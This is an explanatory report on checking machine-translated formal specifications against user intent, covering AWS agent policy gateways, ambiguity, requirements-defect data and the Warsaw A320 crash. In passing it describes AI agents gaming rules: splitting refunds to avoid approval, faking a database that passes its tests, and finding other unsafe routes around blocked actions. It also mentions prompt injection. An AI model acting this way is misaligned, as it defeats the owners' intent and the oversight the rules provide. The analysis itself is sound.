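# Checking that a machine-written specification matches what the user meant

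## From a request to an enforced specification

A formal specification states what a computer system may or must do, in a language whose every expression has one exact meaning. Because the meaning is exact, software can check the system against the specification without anyone's judgment. Writing specifications by hand is slow and takes training, so for most of computing's history few people did it. Now a user can type a sentence in English and have a language model turn it into formal text, a step called translation or autoformalization. Software then holds an AI agent, a program or a mathematical proof to the formal text and does not use the English sentence again.

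The arrangement works only as well as the formal specification matches what the user meant. Once a request has been translated into a specification, computers can now do much of the remaining work, and do it without exceptions. It is an open question whether most failures will then start in the translation.

### What can go missing on the way

The process starts with the user's intent, which is what they want to happen, including anything they did not think to mention. The request is the plain-language text that states this intent. The specification is the formal translation of that request, such as an access rule, the goal of a plan or the statement of a theorem. The last stage is the behaviour of a real system.

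Some of the user's intent is lost before any machine is involved. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026), a paper on software teams that work with AI agents, locates intent in discussions and people's heads, and concludes that the written version never quite matches it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) names four ways the two can differ: the user leaves something out, words it ambiguously, asks for things that conflict, or changes position later. It adds that people often find out what they want only by using the finished program. In those cases, part of the intent did not exist when the user wrote the request.

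Translation can lose more of the request's meaning, and even a small detail can keep a specification from being faithful, that is, from meaning the same as the request. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a guide from Amazon's cloud company, includes a bank rule that limits refunds to $2,500. The formal version compares the refund amount with the number 2500, which is correct only if the bank's refund tool counts in dollars. If it counts in cents, the limit is $25. Another rule in the guide, which bans wire transfers on weekends, can't be translated because the target language can't refer to days of the week. AWS's service sets such rules aside because a forced translation might pass every automatic check and still enforce the wrong thing.

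A specification is too loose if it allows something the user would forbid, and too strict if it forbids something the user would allow. The $25 limit is too strict, and customers would complain to the bank within the day, but nobody complains about a limit that is too loose.

Next, the system may violate the specification, which is the loss that computers are good at preventing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by agents, identifies four gaps between what people want and what runs in production, and argues that checking a program against its specification can close only this one. For the gap between what people require and what the specification contains, the paper relies on a person to approve the specification.

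Finally, the conditions someone assumed while checking may differ from the conditions in use. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed its tests but no longer stored data. The test values followed a pattern, so the program computed each expected answer instead of looking it up. Nobody had specified that the database must keep what users put into it, or tested it with values that a program could not guess. Lorica points out that fixing one of these mistakes would not necessarily have fixed the other.

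A specification can match the request exactly and still fail the user if the request left out something that mattered. Most research on translation measures how well the specification matches the request, because there is no record of what the user meant beyond the request.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks that behaviour, code or a proof meets the specification, from validation, which checks that the specification matches what the user meant. Lecture slides from UC Irvine summarise the two as the questions "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The slides take their longer definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, which defines validation as checking finished software against its written requirements. That is narrower than the second question suggests. NASA's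 software handbook is closer to the sense used here, describing validation as evaluating whether a document defines the right behaviours.

A verifier cannot do validation because the user's intent is not one of its inputs. It takes a specification and the thing to check, and computes whether the thing satisfies the specification. Making the verifier faster or more rigorous does not change this. Wayne, who teaches one of these formal languages, writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify!"

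*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had a Claude model formalize one of the company's code libraries and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a company that sells formal verification, accept that the bugs were real but object to calling the code correct, because a checked proof covers only the specification and the model of the code that went into it.

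Mathematics provides the clearest example because its proof checkers are about as reliable as software gets. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that when a model turns a prose proof into formal code, it can change the meaning until the proof checker accepts the result. They show that the formal version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the prose version. The formal proof still proves the statement in the formal file, but readers cannot treat the checker's approval as a review of the prose. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no program can do for every input. No translator can therefore get every possible text right, but translating one short sentence correctly is still quite possible, particularly if someone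 can ask the person who wrote it.

### The formal languages

Five formal languages, or families of them, carry most of the work.

- Cedar is a language for access rules. Each rule permits or forbids an action, depending on who asks, what they want to do, and any further conditions.
- PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes planning problems. The author lists the available actions with their preconditions and effects, then the starting situation and the goal, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
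- Temporal logic expresses rules about order and time. Its basic operators are "always" and "eventually", and Wayne explains them with traffic lights: at most one light is green, now and in every later state; light four is yellow, now or in some later state.
- Dafny is a programming language with contracts. The programmer states what must be true before a function runs and what the function guarantees afterwards, and a verifier tries to prove that the code keeps the guarantee for all inputs.
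- Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013, is both a programming language and a theorem prover, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. A mathematician states a theorem in it, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows.

### Strict enforcement in one product

Under strict enforcement, software outside the model blocks every action or rejects every result that breaks the specification. Amazon sells such a system for AI agents, called AgentCore Policy, which was fully released on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

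An agent acts by calling tools, such as one that looks up an order or one that pays a refund. In AgentCore, these calls pass through a gateway, a separate piece of software between the agent and its tools. In an example from AWS's *Policy Overview*, an agent tries to refund $450 on order 12345. The gateway gets the user's identity from the login token, and the tool name, order number and amount from the call. It then requests a decision from the policy engine on whether this user may take this action through this gateway with these inputs. The engine checks the request against every rule that applies. One rule permits a user named "refund-agent" to make refunds if `context.input.amount < 500`. The username matches and 450 is less than 500, so the call goes through.

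The engine denies any call that no rule permits, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. The company can first run the rules in a mode that only logs decisions, then switch to one that enforces them.

The gateway is deliberately outside the agent. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises treating the language model as untrusted, because it can make things up and an attacker can slip it commands inside an email or a web page. Instructions in the model's prompt may fail under such an attack. A check in separate software does not depend on the model following its instructions, though it covers only the calls that go through the gateway.

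Users don't have to write Cedar themselves, because a language model drafts it from English. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* shows the refund rule, which lets "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500, beside the English sentence that produces it. One program checks that the draft refers only to tools and inputs that exist, and another looks for logical faults, such as a condition that no call could meet. If either finds a problem, the model tries again. The manual gives the user's last step as "verify generated policies match your requirements". That step is validation in this report's terms, and the software does not do it. AWS warns in its Dogwood guide that automatic validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant."

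### Two refunds of $60

Suppose an online shop puts an AI agent in charge of refunds. Someone at the shop types the request: "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval." The machine writes:

`allow refund(order, amount) if amount ≤ 100 or approved(order)`

It looks right. Then a customer with a $120 order asks for the money back, and the agent pays it in two parts.

| Call | Amount | Test | Decision | Refunded on this order |
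|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 60 ≤ 100 | Allow | $60 |
| 2 | $60 | 60 ≤ 100 | Allow | $120 |

No manager approved anything. The shop had meant the order's total, and the rule tests each payment alone.

The gateway applied the rule correctly to both calls and logged its decisions, so an auditor who compares the log with the rule will find no violation. The shop still lost $120 that a manager might have refused, and no improvement to the gateway would have prevented the loss, because the specification was too loose.

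It is less clear that the translation was unfaithful. "Refunds over $100" can naturally mean single refunds over $100, though it has other readings, and a careful human programmer might have written the same rule. The shop knew which reading it wanted but didn't specify it in the sentence.

The agent may also have an innocent reason for making two payments, such as a customer returning two jackets a week apart. But an agent whose training rewards closing cases quickly has a reason to prefer two payments of $60 to one of $120 that waits for a manager. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* counts this as reward hacking, in which optimization settles on a behaviour because it benefits from a gap between the written requirement and the real one. Strict enforcement doesn't prevent this, since both payments are within the rule.

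The example is invented, but AWS has published a similar one in its Dogwood guide. There, a bank requires a supervisor's approval for a refund of more than $500, and the machine's translation tests `context.input.amount > 500`, which covers only the current call. Under that rule, two refunds of $300 on the same charge need no approval. The bank may want that. Elsewhere in the guide, a rule about transfers does add up earlier payments, because the sentence it was translated from contains the words "total amount".

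Plain Cedar cannot enforce the shop's real rule because, as InfoQ (2026) explains, it looks at one request at a time and cannot describe a sequence of actions. Dogwood, a newer Amazon language compatible with Cedar, can also take earlier actions into account. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists running totals and prior approvals among the conditions Dogwood can express, so a Dogwood rule could add up the refunds on an order. But the history covers only one session. If the customer returns the second jacket in a new conversation, even a correct Dogwood rule starts again from zero, and AWS concedes that rewording the rule cannot fix this. If the shop's rule applies to all refunds on an order, whenever they are paid, the shop has to keep the total in its own order system.

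### Who asks, who reads and who pays

So far "the user" has been one person, but in a company it may be three. A support manager types the request, an engineer can read the formal rule, and the owner loses the $120 if the rule is too loose. If the rule is too strict, a customer goes without a refund that the shop would gladly have paid.

The engineer can work out exactly what the rule does but can't tell from it that the owner meant whole orders. The owner, who knows this, may never see the rule. AWS assigns the final judgment to the person who owns the policy document, and argues that an auditor without a technical background can read Cedar. That is believable for a short rule, but harder to believe for Dogwood's transfer limit, which nests a sum over past events inside a statement that a certain total exists. Readability also would not have helped the shop, because `amount ≤ 100` is easy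 to read and looks just like the sentence it came from.

A newer Amazon service separates these people further. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a preview release in which a language model drafts the rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. There may be no single typed sentence behind a rule, and so no single person who knows what it was meant to say. LoanLogics, a mortgage audit firm that plans to use the service, has to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. The people who wrote those policies work outside the firm.

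Before a team accepts a proposed change, Greenlight shows which recorded calls the change would block. This list is a good way to catch a rule that is too strict, but it would not include the two $60 refunds, because the rule allows them.

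## How much of the risk sits in the specification

The two $60 refunds went wrong although the gateway made no mistake. To compare that kind of failure with an agent simply breaking a rule, take one task at random. Let v be the chance that the agent breaks the rule that applies to the task. Let s be the chance that the rule itself is wrong for the task, whether too loose or too strict. If v and s are independent, the chance that neither failure happens is

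(1 − v)(1 − s)

and the chance of at least one failure is v + s − vs.

Strict enforcement lowers v and does nothing to s. With an invented s of 5%, the numbers look like this:

| Agent breaks the rule (v) | Chance of failure | Share of failures with a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 100% |

The bottleneck argument rests entirely on the last column, which is s divided by the chance of failure. This ratio approaches one as v approaches zero, however small s is. Even if only one rule in a million were wrong, with perfect enforcement wrong rules would be the only cause of failure in this formula.

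The specification can therefore account for a growing share of failures without the risk growing. From the top row to the bottom, that share nearly triples while failures fall from 14.5 per hundred tasks to 5. Someone who reports that "most failures now come from the specification" may be describing an improvement.

Better specifications don't become much more valuable as v falls, either. Halving s prevents 2.25 failures per hundred tasks when v is 10%, and 2.5 when v is zero. But when v is zero, s is the only term in the formula left to improve.

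The formula treats tasks one at a time, so it doesn't show that a wrong rule fails the same way whenever the same situation comes up, while an agent's slips are scattered. A long policy document is also more likely to have at least one rule translated wrongly. If each of 20 rules independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

### Why nobody knows s

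The gateway's log shows how often an agent tried to break a rule, but no log shows how often the rule was wrong, because finding that out requires knowing what the user meant. For this reason, Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls validating specifications the "central bottleneck" for reliable machine-written code. Programmers can test code against a specification, but only the user can judge whether the specification is right.

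Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. It could also drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Language models typically write the first program, which is wrong for a user who wanted the second.

Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, thinks AI makes this old problem worse because models write code faster than people can review it, and their wrong code tends to look right. An earlier bottleneck, according to the article, is that most code has no formal specification, so verification tools have nothing to check it against. Lahiri therefore proposes a few tests where a request is most likely to be misread, and full specifications only where the need for reliability justifies the effort. The article is a call for research funding and says its evidence comes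 mainly from benchmark problems.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and also concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, the planning language, had the right meaning. Enforcing those translations unchecked would give an s of about 70%, and v would hardly matter. But the review also gives reason to doubt that v is near zero in practice. In a study of household agents, runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%, leaving about a third of them. The review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain. These figures show that both rates can be large, but not which is larger in a typical company.

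### When enforcement makes a wrong rule worse

So far we have assumed that s is the same whether or not anyone enforces the rule. This overstates the benefit of enforcement, because an agent or employee who is allowed to depart from a bad rule will sometimes rightly do so.

Suppose an unenforced agent repairs a wrong rule in a fraction r of cases, by noticing the problem and doing what the user wanted. Failures then happen at a rate of

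(1 − s)v + s(1 − r)

without enforcement, and at a rate of s with perfect enforcement. Enforcement reduces failures only if (1 − s)v is greater than sr. With s at 5% and r at one half, the break-even point is a v of about 2.6%. For a careless agent that breaks good rules 10% of the time, enforcement cuts failures from 12% to 5%. For a careful one that breaks them 1% of the time, it raises failures from about 3.5% to 5%.

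The better the agent's judgement, then, the more accurate the rules must be before enforcing them does more good than harm. I don't think this is a reason to let good agents run without enforced rules. The sum weights every failure equally, but a shop may be willing to block ten honest refunds to stop one theft. An attacker who slips instructions into an email can also raise v at will, so a low average v gives little assurance against attacks.

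The repair argument applies mostly to rules that are too strict. A gate can stop a refund, but it can't force an agent to pay one. If an agent understood that the shop meant whole orders, it could still ask a manager before refunding the second $60, even if the gate allowed the refund. Enforcing a rule that is too loose causes harm less directly, when people trust the gate and stop checking what the agent does.

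### A rule for "landed"

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. Two of the 70 people on board died. Software had kept two of the aircraft's braking systems locked for nine seconds after the first wheels touched the ground.

The systems were the ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, and the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the software should release them only after landing. But "landed" is not something a sensor can measure. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the designers used these conditions instead:

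- The spoilers extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached faster than normal. They banked the aircraft against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, which have their own condition based on wheel speed, but they didn't work. Four seconds after touchdown, the reverser levers were at full. The crew couldn't override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, which came on only after the left landing gear registered contact at 1,525 metres. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

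Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, worked out why the condition took so long to become true. At 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes. Even in a perfectly level landing at that speed, the condition would have taken about four seconds to become true. The alternative condition for the spoilers, wheel speed, was not met either, because the tyres were sliding on water instead of turning.

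This sequence can happen without a broken sensor or a bug in the code. The software enforced its condition exactly, but the condition was too strict and prevented an aircraft from braking when it was on the ground and running out of runway.

Leyman's estimates suggest that either a better rule or a slower approach could have saved the flight. They put the distance the aircraft needed to stop at 3,160 metres and the distance available at 2,830, both measured from the start of the runway. With everything else the same, the aircraft would have needed 2,745 metres without the delay, or 2,700 if its excess approach speed had been limited to 20 knots. The Main Commission gives the crew's decisions as the cause, and adds that the aircraft's design limited their ability to brake. Leyman, who had past connections with Airbus and estimated some of the inputs, thinks it pointless to pick out one cause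 when removing any of several would have prevented the crash.

The calculations also show how a rule that is adequate for its author can fall short for its users. By Leyman's figures, the logic works at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in windshear, which leaves a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which leaves a margin of 3 knots, and gusts in those winds can exceed that. A reviewer with only the Airbus manual could reasonably have approved the rule.

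The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency control that would work whether or not the conditions were met. Such a control would again let pilots override the rule when it was wrong, but it would also let them open the reversers at the wrong moment.

### When the agent searches for the gap

An AI agent with a strong incentive to finish tasks might look for weaknesses in its rules, whereas nobody in Warsaw was looking for one in the landing rule. The same overly loose rule therefore becomes more dangerous when such an agent is working under it.

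Suppose one in a thousand ways of completing a task passes through a gap in the rule. An agent that picks a way at random uses the gap 0.1% of the time. An agent that tries a thousand ways and keeps the one with the best score has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding the gap, and will use it if it scores well. So s depends on the agent as well as the rule, and a reassuring value measured with a weak agent may not hold for a strong one.

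Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the same point using Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A formal proxy for "harm" may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but diverge from it when a system optimizes for the proxy. They conclude that a safety specification may have to be highly accurate when the system it governs is good at planning.

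There is some evidence that agents work around blocked actions. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers call this the "verifier tax" and say the finding needs independent replication. It is a bad result for enforcement, but it also doesn't fit the simple view that the specification is the bottleneck. Some of those routes may have been gaps in the rules. Others may have been open because the monitors judged single steps or short stretches of a plan, and so would not have enforced even a correct rule about the whole task.

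### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues relies more on specifications than any current product does. The 17 authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want powerful AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it won't.

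The paper acknowledges that the specification is hard to produce. It ranks ways of producing one from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want". Level 5, where AI writes the parts and people audit every one, is closest to this report's subject. The paper's example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world far outside the conversation, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

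They offer several ways to reduce what the specification has to get right. One is to make it deliberately too strict, so that anything that satisfies it is safe, though it also forbids many safe things. Another is to start with narrow tasks, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, at least in principle, so that further optimization eventually gains nothing. I think the refund agent shows the limit of this last idea. Two $60 payments fully satisfy the shop's rule, but the agent still has an incentive to split the refund.

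The authors answer the objection that specifications are too difficult by arguing that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalize what a system should optimize for. They expect better AI to help by proposing and criticizing specifications and by generating cases where two candidates differ. They may well be right, but this help would come from the same kind of system whose work needs checking.

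Critics have mostly attacked the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, says of the three-part scheme that "you've just moved it around a bit", since someone must now show that the world model matches the world. The speaker likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim, and would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

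*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this case at greater length. A proof covers a system of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for biology or human behaviour, or the measurements needed to start such a model. The essay's best example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal bugs. The tool gave no guarantee about the landing itself, or even against a defective transistor in the computer. By one analysis the essay cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

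One reader replied that the essay attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one actually written. Showing that any given DNA sequence is harmless might require simulating a human body for years, the reader argued, but stopping a machine from making listed pathogens does not. I find this persuasive for the narrow tasks, but it means conceding a lot, because a specification that lists known pathogens leaves out all the others.

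Dalrymple and colleagues address the general worry that world models may be wrong by including that uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound can shrink quickly, and an error rate of one in a thousand reduces it to about 37% after a thousand steps.

### What else can fail

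The critics' objection applies to the refund example as well as the Mars one. Even if the rule is correct and perfectly enforced, the shop can still lose money in at least three ways.

The rule may receive wrong facts. Its condition `approved(order)` looks up a record, and if a manager clicked on the wrong order, the gateway will let the refund through. In Warsaw, by contrast, the measurements were true, but the designers were wrong about what they meant.

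The action may bypass the gate. An agent that can use a web browser might log in to the payment company's site and make the refund there, where the shop's rules don't apply.

A specification may also have no rule that covers a request, such as when a customer asks for store credit instead of money. A gateway that denies everything without a matching permission will refuse, and one that allows everything without a matching prohibition will agree, but nobody at the shop decided on either outcome. Whether this counts as a specification failure depends partly on how failures are classified, since no single rule is wrong but the rules as a whole are too strict or too loose.

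With these in the formula, the specification's share no longer approaches one. If s is still 5%, and we use invented figures of 3% for wrong facts and 2% for actions outside the gate, then with v at zero the chance of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 9.7%. The rule is wrong in only about half of those failures. The bottleneck argument is correct about v, which enforcement removes, but it doesn't show that s is the largest remaining source of failure. Establishing that requires counting real failures.

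### What fifty years of defect counts show

Software engineers have counted mistakes in written requirements since the 1970s. Those requirements were in plain language, so they are closer to the user's request than to a formal specification, but programmers built software from them just as a gateway now enforces a rule.

*Software Requirements* (Bell and Thayer, 1976) studied two projects, one small and one large. The small one was a graduate class at UCLA taught by Barry Boehm. Half the class turned a one-paragraph request for a student job-matching system into 48 pages of requirements. The other half tried to design the system and documented 32 problems with the requirements. Boehm, who watched the two teams argue, estimated that there were more than 50, or more than one per page. Several senior people at the engineering company TRW had earlier looked at the document and thought it better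 than most.

The other project was a missile defence system with a million machine instructions. Its requirements filled 2,500 pages and about 8,250 paragraphs, and two formal reviews found 972 problems. In both projects, more than 30% of the problems were incorrect requirements, rather than missing, inconsistent or unclear ones. Bell and Thayer had expected the early reviews to find mostly missing and unclear requirements, but the data did not support this.

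Later counts vary a lot. In *Identifying and Measuring Quality in a Software Requirements Specification*, Davis, Overmyer and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Victor Basili's team that found 88 errors in the 400-page requirements for the flight software of the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft. That is about one error every five pages, compared with one every two or three in the missile project. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* analyses 588 defects in the system requirements of a five-year project, which ended with about 2,000 such requirements. The project's engineers held a review after every development step, and the requirements changed throughout.

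Defects per page is a crude measure, as Bell and Thayer admit of their own figures. The count depends on who reviews the document and how carefully. In the UCLA class, the students and the researchers classified the same problem reports differently. The researchers found three inconsistencies, while the students recorded none and called such problems ambiguities. Still, none of these documents was close to free of defects, even though professionals wrote most of the documents.

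The share of failures that began in the requirements bears directly on the bottleneck argument. Bell and Thayer report that for large, complex systems, up to 12% of the errors found in code during testing had started there. At that upper figure, a perfect verifier that removed all the other errors would have left 12 of every hundred. The total would have fallen by 88% and the share from the requirements would have risen from 12% to 100%, so these real data follow the same pattern as the table at the start of this section.

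But 12% is probably too low, because testers mostly compare a program with its requirements. If a requirement is wrong and the program follows it, the test passes. Bell and Thayer also say that errors of missing logic made up 8% to 18% of the problems found in testing, and that it was practically impossible to tell how many of those a fuller requirement would have prevented.

Requirements play a larger role in counts of more serious failures. Robyn Lutz's 1993 analysis of 387 software errors from the testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft found that the safety-related ones came mostly from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed in order to work, and from misunderstandings of how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Out of Control* examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and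 attributed 44% of them primarily to the specification, more than to any other phase.

I think the bottleneck argument may explain part of the difference between 12% and 44%, since testing could have removed the coding errors and left the specification errors to cause accidents. But the two figures come from different industries and decades, and 34 incidents that came to a regulator's attention are not a random sample. The published shares also depend on how investigators classify each accident. An investigator who must name one primary cause for Warsaw could count it as a specification failure or as pilot error.

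Practitioners' opinions support the same conclusion. In a 1995 report for the US Naval Research Laboratory, Faulk called requirements the biggest software engineering problem for developers of large systems. In the NaPiRE surveys, which ask companies in many countries about their trouble with requirements, the most frequent complaint has been incomplete or hidden requirements. These are judgements about what causes trouble, and they can't be turned into an estimate of s.

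### Does a late correction cost more?

If wrong specifications are common, the cost of finding them late matters. Boehm claimed that a requirements mistake costs far more to fix after delivery than at the start, up to about 100 times more on large projects, and people who sell early checking have quoted this claim ever since.

Tim Menzies and colleagues studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence that issues took consistently or substantially more effort to resolve when they had waited longer. Boehm's claim that late fixes take more effort therefore doesn't hold as a general law. It may still have been right about the large projects of the 1970s, because the projects in this study all followed a disciplined process with frequent reviews, which might itself keep late fixes easy.

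Neither side measured the cost that matters most for an enforced rule, which is the damage done before somebody notices the mistake. Changing `amount ≤ 100` so that it adds up the refunds on the whole order takes a few minutes whenever it is done, provided the language can express it. Until then, the shop keeps losing money on split refunds, and this could go on for years because customers don't complain about a rule that is too loose. This seems to me a better reason for checking early than the 100-to-1 figure.

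### What carries over to machine translators

The old data measure how badly people write down what they want, and using a language model to translate their requests doesn't change that. If the shop's owner forgets to mention split payments, the omission reaches the specification whoever translates the request. We can split s into q, the chance that the request misses the intent, and t, the chance that the translation misses the request. Then 1 − s = (1 − q)(1 − t), so even with a perfect translator, s would equal q. The defect counts are evidence that q is not small, but they provide almost none about t, because a model may not misread requests the way a systems engineer does.

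TRW's senior staff judged the UCLA document by its general quality and were impressed, but the people who had to use it found something wrong on almost every page. The same will probably happen with machine-written specifications. A model's formal text usually looks tidy, so a reader who forms only a general impression of it will be at least as easy to please.

The way people used to discover these mistakes doesn't carry over to machine-written specifications. Bell and Thayer found that developers often noticed a deficient requirement only when they tried to design something that met it. The UCLA design team then went back and asked the requirements team. When a model translates a request and a gateway enforces the result within seconds, nobody has to work out how to satisfy the rule, so that chance to notice a mistake is lost unless someone deliberately restores it.

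Mistakes may also be less varied. Many engineers wrote the missile system's 8,250 paragraphs, and presumably they misunderstood different things. One model may translate the rules of thousands of companies. If it takes "refunds over $100" to mean single payments for one shop, it will probably do so for most of the others, and they will all have the same gap at the same time. But anyone who finds the mistake in one specification will know to look for it in the rest.

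## Finding what the request leaves open before it is translated

The request "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval" has several meanings, but the rule a model makes from it has only one. Someone who reads only the rule can't tell that the request had other meanings, so the best time to look for them is before the translation.

### Kinds of ambiguity

*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) sorts ambiguity into four kinds for writers of contracts and software requirements. Lexical ambiguity comes from a word with several meanings, and syntactic ambiguity from wording that fits more than one grammatical structure. A sentence is semantically ambiguous if its words and grammar are clear but it has more than one logical form. Pragmatic ambiguity depends on context, for example when a pronoun could refer to either of two things.

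Vagueness and generality are closely related. A vague word such as "tall" has borderline cases that no investigation could settle. A general word such as "cousin" leaves a detail unspecified, in this case whether the person is male or female, but people can understand each other without settling it.

*Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2014) adapted this scheme for engineers whose software must comply with a law. It left out generality, narrowed pragmatic ambiguity to unclear references, and added incompleteness, which means too little detail to act on. Its examples come from US rules for electronic health records.

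| Type | Berry and colleagues | Massey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "We finally reached the bank": a river bank or a money bank? | "medication history for longitudinal care": the full history, or a shorter one for a particular purpose? |
| Syntactic | "The police shot the rioters with guns": who had the guns? | "electronically record, modify, and retrieve": does "electronically" apply to all three verbs? |
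| Semantic | "All linguists prefer a theory": the same theory, or one each? | "compare two or more medication lists": whose lists, and for what? |
| Pragmatic (referential) | "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze": before what freezes? | "each meaningful use objective with a percentage-based measure": which objectives are those? |
| Vagueness | "Tall": does it include a man of 1.8 metres? | "attribute, associate, or link" a test result to a record: how closely? |
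| Generality | "Sue is visiting her cousin": no need to know which sex | Not included |
| Incompleteness | Outside the handbook's scope | "certain users" can adjust notifications: which users? |

Massey and colleagues gave their list to 17 graduate students on a privacy course, who had 50 minutes to mark the ambiguities in 104 lines of the health-records rules. The students found an average of 33 ambiguities each, or about one every three lines, and nearly all of these fitted one of the six types. But the students often disagreed about where the ambiguities were. Their agreement on the number of each type in a paragraph was 0.316, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement on whether a paragraph was free of ambiguity was 0.04. Students who leaned towards policy found over four times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists did,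 while the technologists found nearly twice as many cases of incompleteness as the policy students.

A checklist therefore helps one reader find many ambiguities, and a second reader from another profession will find others. The checklist doesn't help much in deciding which ambiguities matter. The students marked an unintended ambiguity in 48% of the paragraphs they thought engineers could comply with as written.

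### Small words with exact translations

A formal language forces a choice on little words that people use loosely. Take "All lights in the room are connected to a single switch", from Berry and colleagues. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", and leaving aside the word "single", it could mean either of these:

- ∃s ∀l connected(l, s): there is one switch that controls every light.
- ∀l ∃s connected(l, s): every light has a switch, perhaps its own.

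According to the handbook, grammar favours the shared switch, but most people would understand a switch for each light. It advises writing "each" for a property of every member and keeping "all" for a property of the group as a whole. One of its authors once took two envelopes to a post office, where the clerk said that "both cost $1.50". The author handed over $2 and waited for change, but the clerk had meant $1.50 each.

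"Only" should stand directly before the word it limits, but most English speakers put it before the verb whatever they mean. "I only nap after lunch" could mean that the speaker naps at no other time or does nothing else after lunch. Putting "only" before "if" also reverses the implication. "Refund only if a manager approves" becomes refund → approved, which forbids unapproved refunds. Without "only", it becomes approved → refund, which requires the shop to pay every approved refund but also allows unapproved ones.

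The word "or" may or may not allow both options at once, and it is harder to interpret in a sentence that also contains "and". One requirement in the handbook calls for an alert about any aircraft that is not friendly and is on an unknown mission or could reach restricted airspace within five minutes. Whether a friendly aircraft within five minutes of restricted airspace triggers the alert depends on how the reader groups the conditions.

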